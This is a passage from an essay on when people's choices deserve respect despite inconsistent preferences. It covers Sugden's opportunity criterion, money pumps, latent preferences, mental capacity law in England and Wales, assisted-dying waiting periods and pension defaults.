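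The criterion cannot rank two sets of options when each contains something the other lacks. Suppose one shop sells apples and oranges, and another sells apples and pears. To call either shop better, we would need a preference between oranges and pears, and Sugden designed the criterion to do without preferences. Counting items doesn't solve the problem, because ten varieties of pear are not obviously a greater opportunity than one apple and one orange. Many real policies raise the same problem. For example, a tax on sugary drinks that pays for cheaper dentistry makes some combinations of goods unaffordable and others affordable.

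Sugden's criterion also doesn't favour either arrangement of the shelves, because the shopper can buy the same things wherever the cans are. According to Oliver's *On choice inconsistency* (2024), Sugden thinks cafeteria owners may put cake at the front of the counter if that is more profitable, as long as they don't deceive anyone. Oliver doubts that this is always a fair exchange, and would let governments regulate it if society judged it to be manipulation. Sugden's criterion can't settle this disagreement, because the customer has the same options wherever the cake is.

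### Paying 30 pence to end up with the same apple

Tom, whose preferences among apples, oranges and pears run in a circle, is a severe test for this theory. Suppose he starts with an apple and some change:

1. A trader offers him a pear for his apple and 10 pence. He prefers pears to apples, so he accepts.
2. The trader offers him an orange for the pear and 10 pence. He prefers oranges to pears, so he accepts.
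3. The trader offers him the original apple for the orange and 10 pence. He prefers apples to oranges, so he accepts.

Tom now has the apple he started with and is 30 pence poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump, and some think it shows that preferences like Tom's are irrational.

Sugden doesn't deny the loss, but he thinks of the continuing person as the choosers at each moment taken together. Tom wanted the pear and bought it, then wanted the orange and bought that, and then wanted the apple. Sugden says a similar character got to act on each want while he had it. Each trade was Tom's own, not the result of an alien self or a weak will.

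In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden describes an ideal "responsible agent", who never complains to others about how his private choices turn out, because he is responsible for them. Tom may regret the 30 pence, but under this ideal he can't complain that somebody should have stopped him. Sugden adds that it was perhaps a mistake to present the ideal so uncritically.

Sugden shows that this view is coherent with a formal example. Joe can buy a lottery ticket for £11, and can later sell it back for £9. When he is unhappy he likes risk and thinks the ticket is worth more than £11. When he is happy he thinks it is worth less than £9. If he buys in one mood and sells in the other, he loses £2. There are three possible outcomes:

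- *x*: Joe never buys, and keeps his money.
- *y*: Joe buys and then sells, so he has no ticket and is £2 poorer.
- *z*: Joe buys the ticket and keeps it.

Economists often treat such a person as two selves with different preferences. On that approach, Joe would be better off if he could not buy, or if he could not sell after buying. This is true whichever self's preferences count, or if both count in some proportion.

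Sugden compares sets of options instead. One outcome dominates another if Joe would rank it at least as high in every mood he might be in. One set is at least as good as another if, for every outcome in the second, the first contains an outcome that dominates it. Since *x* dominates *y*, adding *y* to a set that contains *x* gives Joe nothing of value. But once he has bought the ticket, *x* is no longer available. He must choose between *y* and *z*, and neither dominates the other, because he would sell in one mood and hold in the other. So having both *y* and *z* is better for him than having *z* alone. Sugden then applies the same rule to the first period, writing the options as sets within sets:

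{{*x*}, {*y*, *z*}} is better than {{*x*}, {*z*}}, which is better than {{*x*}}.

Joe does best when he is free both to buy and to sell, even though only this arrangement lets him waste £2.

The result depends on judging each step separately. Someone who judges the whole path will object that it ends in *y*, which Joe would never choose over *x* in any mood. Sugden can't answer this objection with his mathematics, because it assumes that what matters is being able to act on each want when it comes. The mathematics does show that a person can hold this view without contradiction, and Sugden claims no more than that for it.

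Competition also makes the money pump less alarming. In Sugden's 2004 model, traders compete for the profits from customers with inconsistent preferences, and in his 2018 paper competition drives these profits to zero. A trader with no rivals could keep charging Tom for swaps until he ran out of money, but if one trader charges him 10 pence a swap, another can offer the same swap for 5.

### The attack on latent preferences

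Many behavioural economists respond to unstable choices by looking for more stable preferences behind them. They judge a person's welfare by her latent preferences, the ones she would reveal if she had full information, unlimited attention, complete self-control and unlimited ability to reason. When her actual choices differ from these preferences, they treat the difference as an error that policy might correct. Sugden says they picture each person as having an "inner rational agent" who deals with the world through an error-prone psychological shell.

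Sugden objects that nobody has described how this inner agent reasons. Thoma divides his argument into two parts. The empirical part concerns what explains people's choices. If cake at eye level sells better because it draws attention to taste, then fruit at eye level may sell better because it draws attention to health. Psychologists explain both choices in the same way, and their explanation gives no basis for calling one of them correct. In the normative part, Sugden imagines SuperReasoner, a perfectly informed and strong-willed counterpart of the customer. She would still respond to whatever caught her attention, and she would still have to weigh taste against health and cost, with no uniquely correct way to do so.

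Sunstein replied, in Sugden's paraphrase, that some errors are so obvious and so costly that nobody needs a definition of error before correcting them. Sunstein supports rules that make manufacturers produce more efficient cars, because buyers neglect fuel costs even when a label shows them. Sugden asks whether buyers agree that they neglect these costs. If they don't, a contractarian has no argument for them. But most people will admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they might welcome a regulator who makes the important clauses prominent. This test is sensible, and it makes Sugden's position less extreme than it sounds, because people can authorise others to correct errors they acknowledge.

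### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

Bernheim and Rangel, whose method discards only clear mistakes, don't assume that everybody has a complete set of latent preferences. They rank one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Otherwise they leave the two unranked.

Their rule can handle Tom's circular choices. Suppose someone offers him all three fruits at once and he takes the apple. He has now chosen an apple when a pear was available, so the pear no longer beats the apple. The apple still beats the orange and the orange still beats the pear, but the apple and the pear are unranked against each other, so the ranking is no longer circular. The rule also implies that the three trades left Tom worse off, because he would presumably never choose an apple alone over an apple and 30 pence. Sugden agrees that this is a loss but, unlike someone who judges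 policies by their outcomes, he has no reason to stop the trading before it starts.

Thoma accepts most of Sugden's attack and strengthens it with a dilemma. If latent preferences are states that people are actually in when they choose, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are instead the preferences people would have in better conditions, they may be a poor guide to what people care about now. For example, even if learning every available fact would leave you with no desire to read, it would not follow that reading is against your interests today.

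Thoma argues that Bernheim and Rangel avoid both problems if their method starts from people's desires about the features of options. For example, a cafeteria customer wants her snacks to be tasty, healthy and cheap. One snack is tasty and healthy but expensive, another is tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and a third is healthy and cheap but bland. Her desires are too imprecise to settle which is best, so she takes whichever is at eye level. Thoma treats each choice as a permissible way of balancing the customer's desires, and concludes that none was a mistake. The liquorice that the customer never takes is different, because it presumably serves her desires less well than the other snacks. Thoma can therefore explain why only the steady choices produce a ranking, without supposing that they come from an inner rational agent.

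Sugden answers that context-dependence "goes all the way down". The sight of a salad may make health seem more important to the customer, just as the smell of a cake may make pleasure seem so, and her underlying desires are therefore no more stable than her choices. This would be a serious problem if Thoma needed one fixed set of desires to work out what the customer should eat, but it is less of a problem for the rule itself. If the customer's desires change from day to day and she still never takes liquorice, then liquorice is a worse option under all of those desires.

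The word "never" causes more trouble in practice. A single impulsive purchase of liquorice leaves it unranked, unless there is evidence that the purchase was a mistake. If people reverse about a quarter of their choices within a few minutes, the rule will leave many pairs unranked. Thoma admits that this may limit the rule's usefulness, but points out that Sugden's criterion is incomplete too.

Sugden and Bernheim also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one of Bernheim's examples, Norma chooses a yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. It contains pears, and if she had looked, she would have chosen the apples in the red box. Sugden accepts that correcting her may be unobjectionable. But he rejects Bernheim's main application, an experiment in which people valued the same investment under two descriptions, one giving the sum it would pay out and the other its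 rate of return. When people who misunderstood compound interest gave two different values, the researchers treated the value given for the payout description as correct. Sugden compares the descriptions to two languages, neither more correct than the other, and doubts that ordinary people work out a payout before they answer.

Whether Sugden's objection holds depends on whether people are acting on a false belief. Suppose someone invests £100 at 7 per cent a year for ten years. It will grow to about £197, but a person who forgets that interest earns interest will expect £170. If she says she expects £170, she has made a factual mistake. If she just names a price that feels right, she has no false belief to correct, and the objection holds. Failing a test on compound interest does not show which of these she did.

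Oliver agrees with Bernheim about very obvious mistakes, such as confusing a box of peaches with a box of bananas, but suspects that they account for few of the inconsistencies that economists find. Thoma questions correcting even these mistakes, because anyone who defers to people's ends even when they are wrong about what is good for them needs a reason not to defer to their mistaken choice of means as well. Sugden's test provides a reason in some cases, since Norma would probably thank whoever told her about the pears.

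### Grill on the self that does the identifying

Sugden has argued that most people, most of the time, identify more naturally with the self that buys and sells than with the self that makes plans. Grill objects that something must be doing the identifying. A person who declares that he is his acting selves has reflected on his life, so the declaration comes from a reflective self. That self knows that many of its choices rest on mistakes, so it seems to have no reason to side with them over its preferences.

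Sugden answers a similar worry in his reply to the economist Christian Schubert, who read him as requiring people to endorse their future preferences unconditionally. Sugden says that this endorsement is "no more than a delegation of future decisions to itself in the future". When the time comes, the person may deliberate carefully, follow a whim, or act on tastes that she has spent years cultivating. In his 2018 paper, Sugden adds that a person's selves at different times divide responsibility between them. Each self decides for its own period and accepts the others' authority to decide for theirs, and the person identifies with the decisions of all these selves.

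This answers the first half of Grill's objection. Sugden can agree that people reflect, since he describes his own valuing of opportunity as a considered judgement. He denies only that they must approve of each thing they choose. So the shopper can regard the purchase as his own without thinking it wise.

The second half is harder to answer, because people who delegate usually set limits. Someone who knows herself well might let her evening self choose the wine but not decide whether to drive home. Yet in Sugden's formal theory, an opportunity to restrict one's own future options has no value, which is hard to believe in the case of a smoker who wants to quit.

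Sugden accepts that some people would choose to have others enforce constraints on them, for example to resist addictive products, and that his criterion may need amending for such cases. He also notes that a competitive market can't be relied on to help them, because firms will sell people both ways to bind themselves and ways to escape. But he thinks these cases are exceptional and critics pay them too much attention. In his view, most people whose choices are inconsistent are not struggling with temptation. That is plausible for snacks and weekend plans, but Sugden later conceded that he had perhaps been too casual in doubting how often people have self-control problems.

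### What people pay to decide for themselves

Because Sugden's theory depends on what people actually value, experiments can count for or against it. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested whether people value making a decision for more than its results. Participants could keep a decision or delegate it to an agent. They stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for them to delegate, which showed when the two options were equally attractive to them. Later they put a cash value on the gamble each option had involved, now presented as a plain lottery. People who cared only about the money would have valued both lotteries equally. A large majority put a lower value on the lottery that matched keeping control, so they had been giving up money to make the decision themselves.

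Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a simpler design. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately reported how likely they thought each was to succeed. If participants had wanted only to maximise their expected earnings given those beliefs, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of decisions, but they did so in 64.9 per cent. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings to keep control. Overconfidence can't easily explain the gap, because the 56.4 per cent figure is based on the participants' own beliefs.

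T. M. Scanlon's account of the value of choice in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) helps to interpret these results. He distinguishes three reasons for wanting to choose. Choice has instrumental value when it tends to get people what they will like, as when they order from a menu. It has representative value when they want the result to reflect their own taste or judgement. For example, someone may want to choose the pictures for his walls even though a decorator would do it better. Choice has symbolic value when adults normally make a decision for themselves, so that taking it away from someone suggests that he is not competent.

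Both experiments were designed to remove instrumental value, so the premium must come from something else. Later work points towards representative value. Ferreira, in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, reports experiments in France and Japan comparing three motives: independence from others, power and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, but only self-reliance was a significant motive. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that people want their own choices to shape what happens to them. This would explain an earlier finding that people refuse to use algorithms that predict much better than they do, unless they can adjust the results slightly.

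There is less evidence for symbolic value. *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), a doctoral thesis from Hamburg, found that people who cared more about self-determination valued decision rights more, and that aversion to paternalism was not a significant motive. But a laboratory is a poor place to look for symbolic value, because letting a partner's quiz answer determine your payment is hardly an insult in the way that it is when a shopkeeper refuses to sell you lemonade for your own good, treating you as less competent than his other customers.

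These experiments give Sugden only partial support. They show that many people will pay to control what happens to them, which makes it more credible that they value opportunity for more than its results. But someone who bets on his own quiz answer is relying on his own knowledge, while a purchase that depends on shelf height reflects much less of the buyer. Neither of the 2014 experiments tested whether people would still pay for control after learning that an irrelevant detail would sway them.

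People who value control may also want more than a wide range of options. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient, because it makes too little use of what psychologists know about agency. In response to a similar criticism, Sugden argues that people can look after their sense of agency as they do their health, by choosing among the options they have. For example, someone might take a more interesting job over a better-paid one. This is a fair reply as long as such jobs exist, and a larger set of options is more likely to include them.

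Some older experiments come closer to testing his claim about unstable wants. People tend to choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but when asked to price the bets separately, they often put a higher price on the one with the large prize. Oliver reports that when the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein explained this inconsistency to people who had shown it, most did not want to change their answers. Some may only have been reluctant to admit a mistake, but these people knew that their preferences had reversed with the form of the question and still stood by both answers, much as Sugden does with his can of lemonade.

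## What a choice needs in order to count

None of the grounds considered so far would protect the choices of a sleepwalker. The people who stood by their inconsistent answers to Sarah Lichtenstein, by contrast, were awake and sober, and they understood which bets they were comparing. Kant's right to independence belongs to beings who can set ends, and Darwall's authority belongs to people who can make claims and recognise other people's. Mill requires a tolerable amount of common sense, and Rawls requires the two moral powers to the degree that cooperation demands. Sugden comes closest to requiring nothing, but even he accepts that someone may correct Norma about which fruit is in the yellow box.

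These conditions could undermine much of the case for respecting people's choices. If a choice counts only when the preference behind it is informed, coherent and stable, the shopper's purchase doesn't count. The evidence about shelves would then weaken the arguments from dignity and standing as much as it weakens the best-judge argument.

### The unsafe bridge

Mill says that if a man steps onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him "without any real infringement of his liberty". He reasons that people are free when they do what they want, and this man does not want to fall. If a fall is possible but not certain, Mill thinks others should warn the man and then let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

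Mill's verdict is more convincing than his explanation. If liberty is doing what one desires, anybody who claims to know what a person really desires can override his choice and say that his liberty is intact. Grill adds that the man probably does prefer crossing to taking another route, because he believes the bridge is safe. He has two preferences that cannot both be satisfied, and seizing him frustrates one of them. Grill would still seize him, because his preference for staying out of the river is much stronger.

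A safer explanation is that the man does not know what he is choosing. He means to walk to the other side, and what he will get is a fall. The shopper means to buy a cold, sweet drink, and he gets one. He is ignorant only of why he wanted it. People seldom know all the causes of their wants, so a threshold that required this knowledge would exclude nearly every choice, including most decisions to interfere with other people. (Conly's smokers are harder to place, because they know the risks but may not have taken them in.)

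### Feinberg on voluntary choice

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argues that the law may not stop a competent adult from endangering only himself if his choice is voluntary enough. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, describes Feinberg's guiding metaphor, in which an autonomous person is sovereign over his own affairs, much as a country is over its internal ones. But a choice that stems from ignorance, coercion, derangement or drugs may not come from the person's own will. For Feinberg, stopping such a choice is more like protecting someone from a stranger than like overruling him.

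Hardly any choice is fully voluntary, so Feinberg requires only that a choice be voluntary enough. He sets a higher standard when the possible harm is worse or harder to undo. Buying a can of lemonade risks so little harm that the shopper's choice should easily count as voluntary enough, whichever shelf the can came from.

Grill thinks Feinberg needs this threshold because his rule is so strict. Feinberg lets a voluntary choice defeat every consideration of the chooser's own good, so he has to keep disastrous mistakes from counting as voluntary. Someone who thinks other reasons can outweigh a choice doesn't need to exclude any choices. The other grounds involve the same trade-off between how much weight a choice gets and how many choices count. On Groll's view, a competent patient's will silences considerations of his own good, so it matters a great deal who is competent. Darwall leaves open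 how much weight a demand carries, so he can count demands from people whose competence is in doubt.

Grill also holds that a badly informed choice is still the chooser's own. If you knock over a vase that you could not have seen, you are not to blame, but you should perhaps pick up the pieces and sympathise with the owner, which makes sense only if the action was yours.

### The beef wrap and the hummus wraps

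Grill argues that people's choices and their preferences both deserve respect, independently of each other. Most discussions of respect assume that only one thing does, either choices or some kind of preference. Suppose a vegetarian colleague picks up a beef wrap in the cafeteria by mistake. You have good reason to interfere, since otherwise she will either eat meat or waste time and money getting another lunch. But Grill thinks it would be somewhat disrespectful simply to swap the wrap in her hand for a hummus one. Telling her about the beef would respect both her choice and her preference.

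In Grill's second case, nobody has made a mistake. The colleague has no preference between two hummus wraps and takes the one on the left. You take it from her and give her the other. She is no worse off, but Grill thinks you have clearly failed to respect her, if only slightly. He denies that this is just because people dislike interference, and thinks her choice would deserve some respect even if she didn't mind.

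The second case resembles the shopper's, because someone who is indifferent may take whatever is nearest. But the intuition is weak when the colleague doesn't mind, and some people will think the swap is wrong only because of the grabbing. Grill's house example is more persuasive. A buyer studies two houses in detail, finds that their different advantages balance exactly, and buys one. Interfering with the purchase would be quite disrespectful even if she had no preference and would be happier in the other house, and bad manners alone can't explain why.

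Preferences can also deserve respect when the person who has them makes no choice. Suppose you are taking someone hiking who has brought no outdoor clothing, and you have to decide whether to lend her a trendy jacket or a windproof one. You know that she always prefers trendy jackets, even on hikes. Grill thinks this gives you some reason to lend her the impractical one.

### Extra weight for better preferences

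Grill openly lets preference quality back in when he gives extra weight to what he calls true preferences. These are an informed and coherent subset of the preferences that a person already has. His method for finding them has three steps:

1. Consider only the preferences that your action would affect.
2. Ask whether the world could satisfy all of them together.
3. If it could not, drop preferences until it could, giving up as little as possible in number and intensity.

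Oedipus, for example, preferred marrying Jocasta to marrying anyone else, and preferred marrying anyone else to marrying his mother. Since Jocasta was his mother, one of these preferences must be discarded. The method doesn't require working out what Oedipus would want if he were perfectly informed and rational, so it avoids Sugden's objection that nobody can say how an inner rational agent would reason.

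It can even give Tom a ranking of fruit. Suppose he would pay 30 pence to have an apple instead of an orange, 30 pence to have an orange instead of a pear, and 10 pence to have a pear instead of an apple. Dropping the weakest preference, for a pear over an apple, leaves the apple first and the pear last.

The weak point is Grill's proposal to measure the intensity of preferences by what people would sacrifice. In one of his examples, someone would pay $5 to eat a cake and $7 to keep it, so keeping it takes priority. But arbitrary numbers changed the sums that Ariely's students named far more than they changed the students' rankings. A cue that raised the first sum by half, to $7.50, would reverse the result. The method also does little to settle the shopper's case, because his thirst and his dislike of sweet drinks are about equally strong. On Grill's view, the shopper's choice still deserves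 some respect.

Giving extra weight to informed preferences can also undermine some very stable ones. Grill considers an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who needs a blood transfusion and may be carrying a card that records a choice to refuse it. Many Witnesses also want to live forever in a future paradise on Earth, but Grill thinks that nothing could satisfy this preference, so it is not a true one. Without it, the patient's wish to recover may outweigh the refusal, and others then have some reason to give the blood against the patient's choice. Grill doesn't say that this reason is decisive. But a doctor who acted on it would be overriding a very stable refusal by deciding which of the patient's religious hopes could come true.

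### Having the final say and living by one's values

Valdman (2007), in *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences*, ties respect to the quality of preferences more closely than Grill does. He argues that a state that respects its citizens as persons has a duty to help them satisfy their autonomous preferences, though other considerations may outweigh it. In his view, these preferences are worthy of respect because of whatever makes them autonomous, which other preferences lack. Philosophers have proposed that an autonomous preference must have the right kind of history, fit the rest of the person's character, or respond to good reasons. Valdman contrasts Mary's preference for painting, which does well on all three tests, with Jim's preference for detective fiction, which does badly on all of them.

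The shopper normally dislikes sweet drinks, so his sudden wish for lemonade is closer to Jim's preference than to Mary's. But Valdman's duty is a duty to help. If a government refused to subsidise Jim's novels on these grounds, the same grounds would not entitle it to confiscate them. A government can reasonably set a higher standard for preferences it spends public money on than for those it leaves people free to act on.

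David Enoch explains why the two demands differ by distinguishing two values that people call autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over matters that are one's own business. Non-alienation is living in line with one's deep commitments. A host who remembers that a guest is vegetarian and cooks accordingly, without asking, protects her from alienation but doesn't give her a say. If she picks up a beef wrap by mistake, she has had her say, but eating it would go against her values.

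Non-alienation depends on the quality of a person's preferences, because someone whose commitments changed by the hour would have nothing stable to live by. Sovereignty requires only that the person be able to decide. The shopper therefore has a full claim to sovereignty, but non-alienation is barely at stake because a can of lemonade has no bearing on his commitments.

Lillehammer (2012), in *Autonomy, Value and the First Person*, similarly distinguishes "choice autonomy", which is freedom from coercion over a range of reasonable options, from "agent autonomy", which is actually reflecting on one's options, planning and acting with some idea of the life one is living. If you see someone buying the most expensive toothpaste in the shop, you may try to talk him out of it, but you would not normally force him. Young children and people with advanced dementia can have choice autonomy without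 agent autonomy. Lillehammer warns against concluding that others need only do what is best for them, because they still have a point of view on what they do, and this can matter. Barilan holds that dignity gives some protection to the choices of people who are not competent, though not at the expense of their other vital interests. Someone with dementia who insists on wearing yesterday's jumper should probably get her way, even if she could not refuse an operation.

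Demanding thresholds may also be disrespectful to the people they exclude. Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, discusses Thomas Hill's example of a wife who devotes herself to her husband's wishes because she believes that this is a woman's proper role. On some theories, she isn't autonomous because false ideas about women's worth motivate her. Marilyn Friedman objects that such theories encourage us to respect fewer people. Daventry replies that calling someone immoral isn't disrespectful merely because she thinks she is good, and that the same is true of calling someone non-autonomous when she thinks she is autonomous. This seems right about definitions, but when the law applies a threshold, somebody else makes the decision for anyone who falls below it.

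### Mental capacity in England and Wales

For adults in England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the threshold. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, explains that the law presumes people aged 16 or over to have capacity. To lack it for a particular decision, a person must be unable to do at least one of four things:

- understand the relevant information
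- retain it for long enough to decide
- use or weigh it in deciding
- communicate the decision

The inability must also result from an impairment of, or disturbance in, the mind or brain. Under section 1(4), nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because they make an unwise decision.

These rules test the chooser's abilities, not the preferences that result. Knutzen illustrates the difference with Adam and Eve. Under one kind of theory, they are autonomous only if they leave the forbidden fruit alone. Under another, they must be able to appreciate the reasons for and against eating it, but they can eat it and still be autonomous. The Act is closer to the second kind. A patient can have all four abilities even if they would have answered differently yesterday, or after hearing survival rates instead of death rates.

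Pugh also describes capacity as a "range property". The underlying abilities come in degrees, but everyone who has enough of them has capacity equally. A patient who reasons brilliantly therefore has no stronger right to refuse an operation than one who barely has enough ability.

In the best-known statement of this right, Lord Donaldson said in *Re T* (1992) that an adult with capacity may refuse treatment whether the reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". But pressure from another person can invalidate a refusal, and the court did not uphold T's. She was pregnant and had been in a car accident, and she refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The judges found that her mother's influence had undermined her decision.

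*King's College Hospital v C* (2015) took the principle further. C, a woman of 50, had damaged her kidneys in an attempt to kill herself, and she refused dialysis although her doctors thought she would probably recover. She had valued youth, looks and an expensive way of life, and she dreaded growing old without her "sparkle". Mr Justice MacDonald acknowledged that her decision would horrify many people, but held that the hospital had not shown that she lacked capacity. She could weigh the prospect of recovery, but other things mattered more to her.

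In *Re E*, by contrast, Mr Justice Jackson found that a woman with anorexia lacked capacity to refuse treatment because her need not to gain weight "overpowers all other thoughts". Pugh suggests that the word "weigh" implicitly brings rationality into the Act. Giving a consideration little weight is different from being unable to weigh it, but a judge cannot observe that inability directly and has to infer it partly from what the patient wants and how she explains it. Poor preferences can therefore be evidence that a patient lacks capacity, even though they can't disqualify her on their own.

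### Raising the threshold when more is at stake

Some people object that a single threshold is too crude, and that a patient who refuses a lifesaving transfusion should have to show more ability than one who refuses a plaster. The court in *Re T* took this view: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

Charles Culver and Bernard Gert noticed an awkward result of requiring more capacity for riskier choices. If refusing a treatment is dangerous and accepting it is safe, a patient might have enough capacity to accept it but not to refuse it, although she has to weigh the same information either way. Doctors would then question her capacity mainly when she disagreed with them, and the ban on overruling unwise decisions would protect very few of them.

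Pugh considers three defences of a rising threshold. One is that serious decisions are harder to understand. Many are, but someone who is bleeding heavily can easily understand why refusing blood is dangerous, and a board game with nothing at stake can be very complicated. According to Pugh, the law since the Act has accepted only a weaker rule, which requires more ability when a risky decision also involves more complex information.

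Another defence is that being better at making decisions makes a person's autonomy more valuable, so that it can outweigh a greater risk. Pugh replies that getting better at choosing lunch doesn't make it more important for others to respect your choice of lunch. The importance of respecting a choice depends on how much the decision matters to the life you want to lead.

The best defence of a threshold that rises with the stakes is that assessors make mistakes. Letting a patient who lacks capacity refuse treatment is much worse if she will die as a result, so perhaps assessors should demand more of her. But a higher threshold also takes decisions away from more patients who do have capacity, and Pugh argues that this mistake may also become worse as the stakes rise. Forcing someone to undergo dialysis is a greater wrong than making them wear a plaster. He leaves room for a revised version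 of the rule, but the risk of error is a better reason to assess patients more carefully than to require them to be better at deciding, because a second doctor can reduce both kinds of mistake.

### Where the law wants a settled wish

Laws on assisted dying are stricter. The Belgian Euthanasia Act, as quoted by the Belgian Constitutional Court (2015), requires the request to be "voluntary, well-considered and repeated". If a conscious patient is not in the final stage of an illness, at least a month must pass between the written request and the euthanasia, according to the European Institute of Bioethics' *The Belgian law provides for 2 specific instances of euthanasia*. In the Netherlands, the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Voluntary and well-considered request* explains that the patient must have thought carefully, with adequate information and a clear understanding of the illness,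 but need not put the request in writing.

In the Australian state of Victoria, a patient seeking assisted dying makes a first request, sees two doctors, signs a written declaration and then makes a final request. The Parliament of Victoria's *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill* (2025) gives nine days as the minimum time between the first and final requests. Legislators have since voted to shorten it to five days, and the Victorian Department of Health expects the change to take effect in April 2027.

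England and Wales have no such law. A bill to allow assisted dying for terminally ill adults would have required a "clear, settled and informed wish". Humanists UK's *Life expectancy access rule expanded from six to 12 months* reports that applicants would also have had to wait seven days after one assessment and 14 days after another. The House of Commons passed the bill in 2025, but it stalled in the House of Lords. Supporters brought back an almost identical bill, which MPs rejected by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026 (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*).

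C did not have to wait or ask twice, although she too would die if others did as she said. So the gravity of a decision can't be why the law demands stability. A more important difference is what other people have to do. To override C's refusal, her doctors would have had to treat her body against her will. A patient who requests euthanasia asks a doctor to do something that would otherwise be a serious crime. The friend who wonders whether the shopper will still want his drink in five minutes is in a similar position to that doctor, though with much less at stake, because the shopper is asking for her help.

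Waiting also affects requests for help and refusals of treatment differently. If a doctor waits nine days before helping someone to die, the patient may suffer for longer or die before the period ends, but nobody has forced anything on her. If doctors honoured a refusal of dialysis only after it had lasted nine days, they would have to dialyse the patient by force in the meantime. A refusal of urgent treatment therefore can't be tested for stability without overriding the patient.

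Repeated requests guard against pressure as well as changes of mind. Opponents of the British bill feared that relatives might pressure vulnerable people, and a second conversation gives a doctor another chance to notice. Consumer law handles changes of mind more gently, by letting the buyer decide whether to act on them. Someone in Britain who buys shoes online can usually cancel within 14 days, so the seller doesn't have to check whether the wish is settled.

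Asking people twice whether they want to die would turn away some whose wish is real. Suppose that on each occasion people have a 15 per cent chance of departing from the answer they generally favour. Among those who generally do not want to die, 15 per cent would say yes if asked once, but only about 2 per cent would say yes twice. Among those who generally do want to die, about 28 per cent would say no at least once if asked twice. Real requests for euthanasia are surely much steadier than this, so fewer people would be wrongly turned away, but there would still be some.

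The calculation also assumes that the two answers are independent, which they rarely are. The patient usually answers the same doctor, in the same place, after hearing the same account of what hospice care could offer. Someone whose wish depends on that account could repeat the wish every week for a month. The waiting periods screen out wishes that fade with time, but a wish that would have changed in another setting can outlast them all.

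## What changes when a different setting would have reversed the choice

A pension decision can last for decades, even if the person made it in a minute and would have decided differently had the form listed the options in another order. Suppose Ruth starts a job that pays £30,000 a year, and her employer asks how much of her pay should go into her pension. She can choose 3 per cent, which is £75 a month, or 8 per cent, which is £200. She has bills to pay and would also like a comfortable old age, and neither consideration is clearly stronger. She will choose whichever rate the form lists first.

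Defaults affect whether people save for retirement and how much they contribute. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) describes an American employer that began to enrol new staff in its pension plan unless they opted out. Initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent. The default contribution rate was 3 per cent, and a majority kept it, although fewer than 1 per cent of earlier recruits had chosen that rate.

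These figures describe groups. Ivanković and Moles (2025) point out in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view* that someone who designs a setting may be able to predict how it will shift choices overall without knowing what any particular person will do. Ruth's employer would rarely know that she would have answered differently. But suppose it does know. If that knowledge doesn't justify overriding her, a suspicion won't either.

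The grounds for respecting choices apply to her case in different ways, depending on what has happened so far:

| Ground | Ruth chose 3 per cent but would have chosen 8 on another form | Nobody has chosen yet | Ruth chose 8 per cent in January and 3 in June | A seller designed the form to produce 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian independence | Her choice stands, because the wages are hers | Either default is acceptable if she can easily change it | Follow June, unless she gave someone the right to hold her to 8 | The seller wrongs her if the form deceives her |
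| Standing to make demands | Her choice stands, because the decision is hers | Others owe her a real chance to decide | Follow June, because she can release others from January's instruction | She can hold the seller to account, and still decides for herself |
| Mill's individuality | A general rule protects her choice, even if she gave it little thought | Better to make her think about it | Let her change her mind and learn from it | Bad if the form works by stopping her from thinking |
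| State neutrality | The state may not override her because it admires thrift | The state may not set a default for that reason | No answer | No direct answer |
| Sugden's opportunity | Her choice stands, because overriding it takes away an option | No ranking, since both defaults leave both rates open | Follow June | Bad if the seller deceives or obstructs her |

### Ruth chose 3 per cent

Ruth chose on a form to have 3 per cent deducted from her pay. Her employer knows that she would have chosen 8 per cent on the other form, and wonders whether it may deduct 8 per cent instead.

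The fact that a different form would have changed Ruth's answer can't by itself justify moving her from 3 per cent to 8, because it counts equally against both rates. If she had received the other form and ticked 8, the same reasoning would have required the employer to move her down to 3. To move her in one direction only, the employer needs a further reason, presumably that 8 per cent is better for her.

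The employer might say that Ruth really prefers 8 per cent, but she had no settled preference before she saw the form, and Sugden doubts that latent preferences of this kind exist. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, also rejects latent preference as a standard, but thinks that outsiders can use a different one to judge whether people are choosing badly.

Sunstein and Thaler have better evidence that other people might choose as well as Ruth does. In a study by Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, employees looked at the retirement incomes they could expect from three investment portfolios, without being told which was which. One was their own, and the other two matched their colleagues' average and median choices. On average, the employees liked the average portfolio as much as their own, and only 20 per cent preferred their own to the median one. This is a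 good reason to show Ruth what her colleagues have chosen. It would be a reason to replace her choice only if our sole reason for respecting that choice were that it is a sign of what is good for her.

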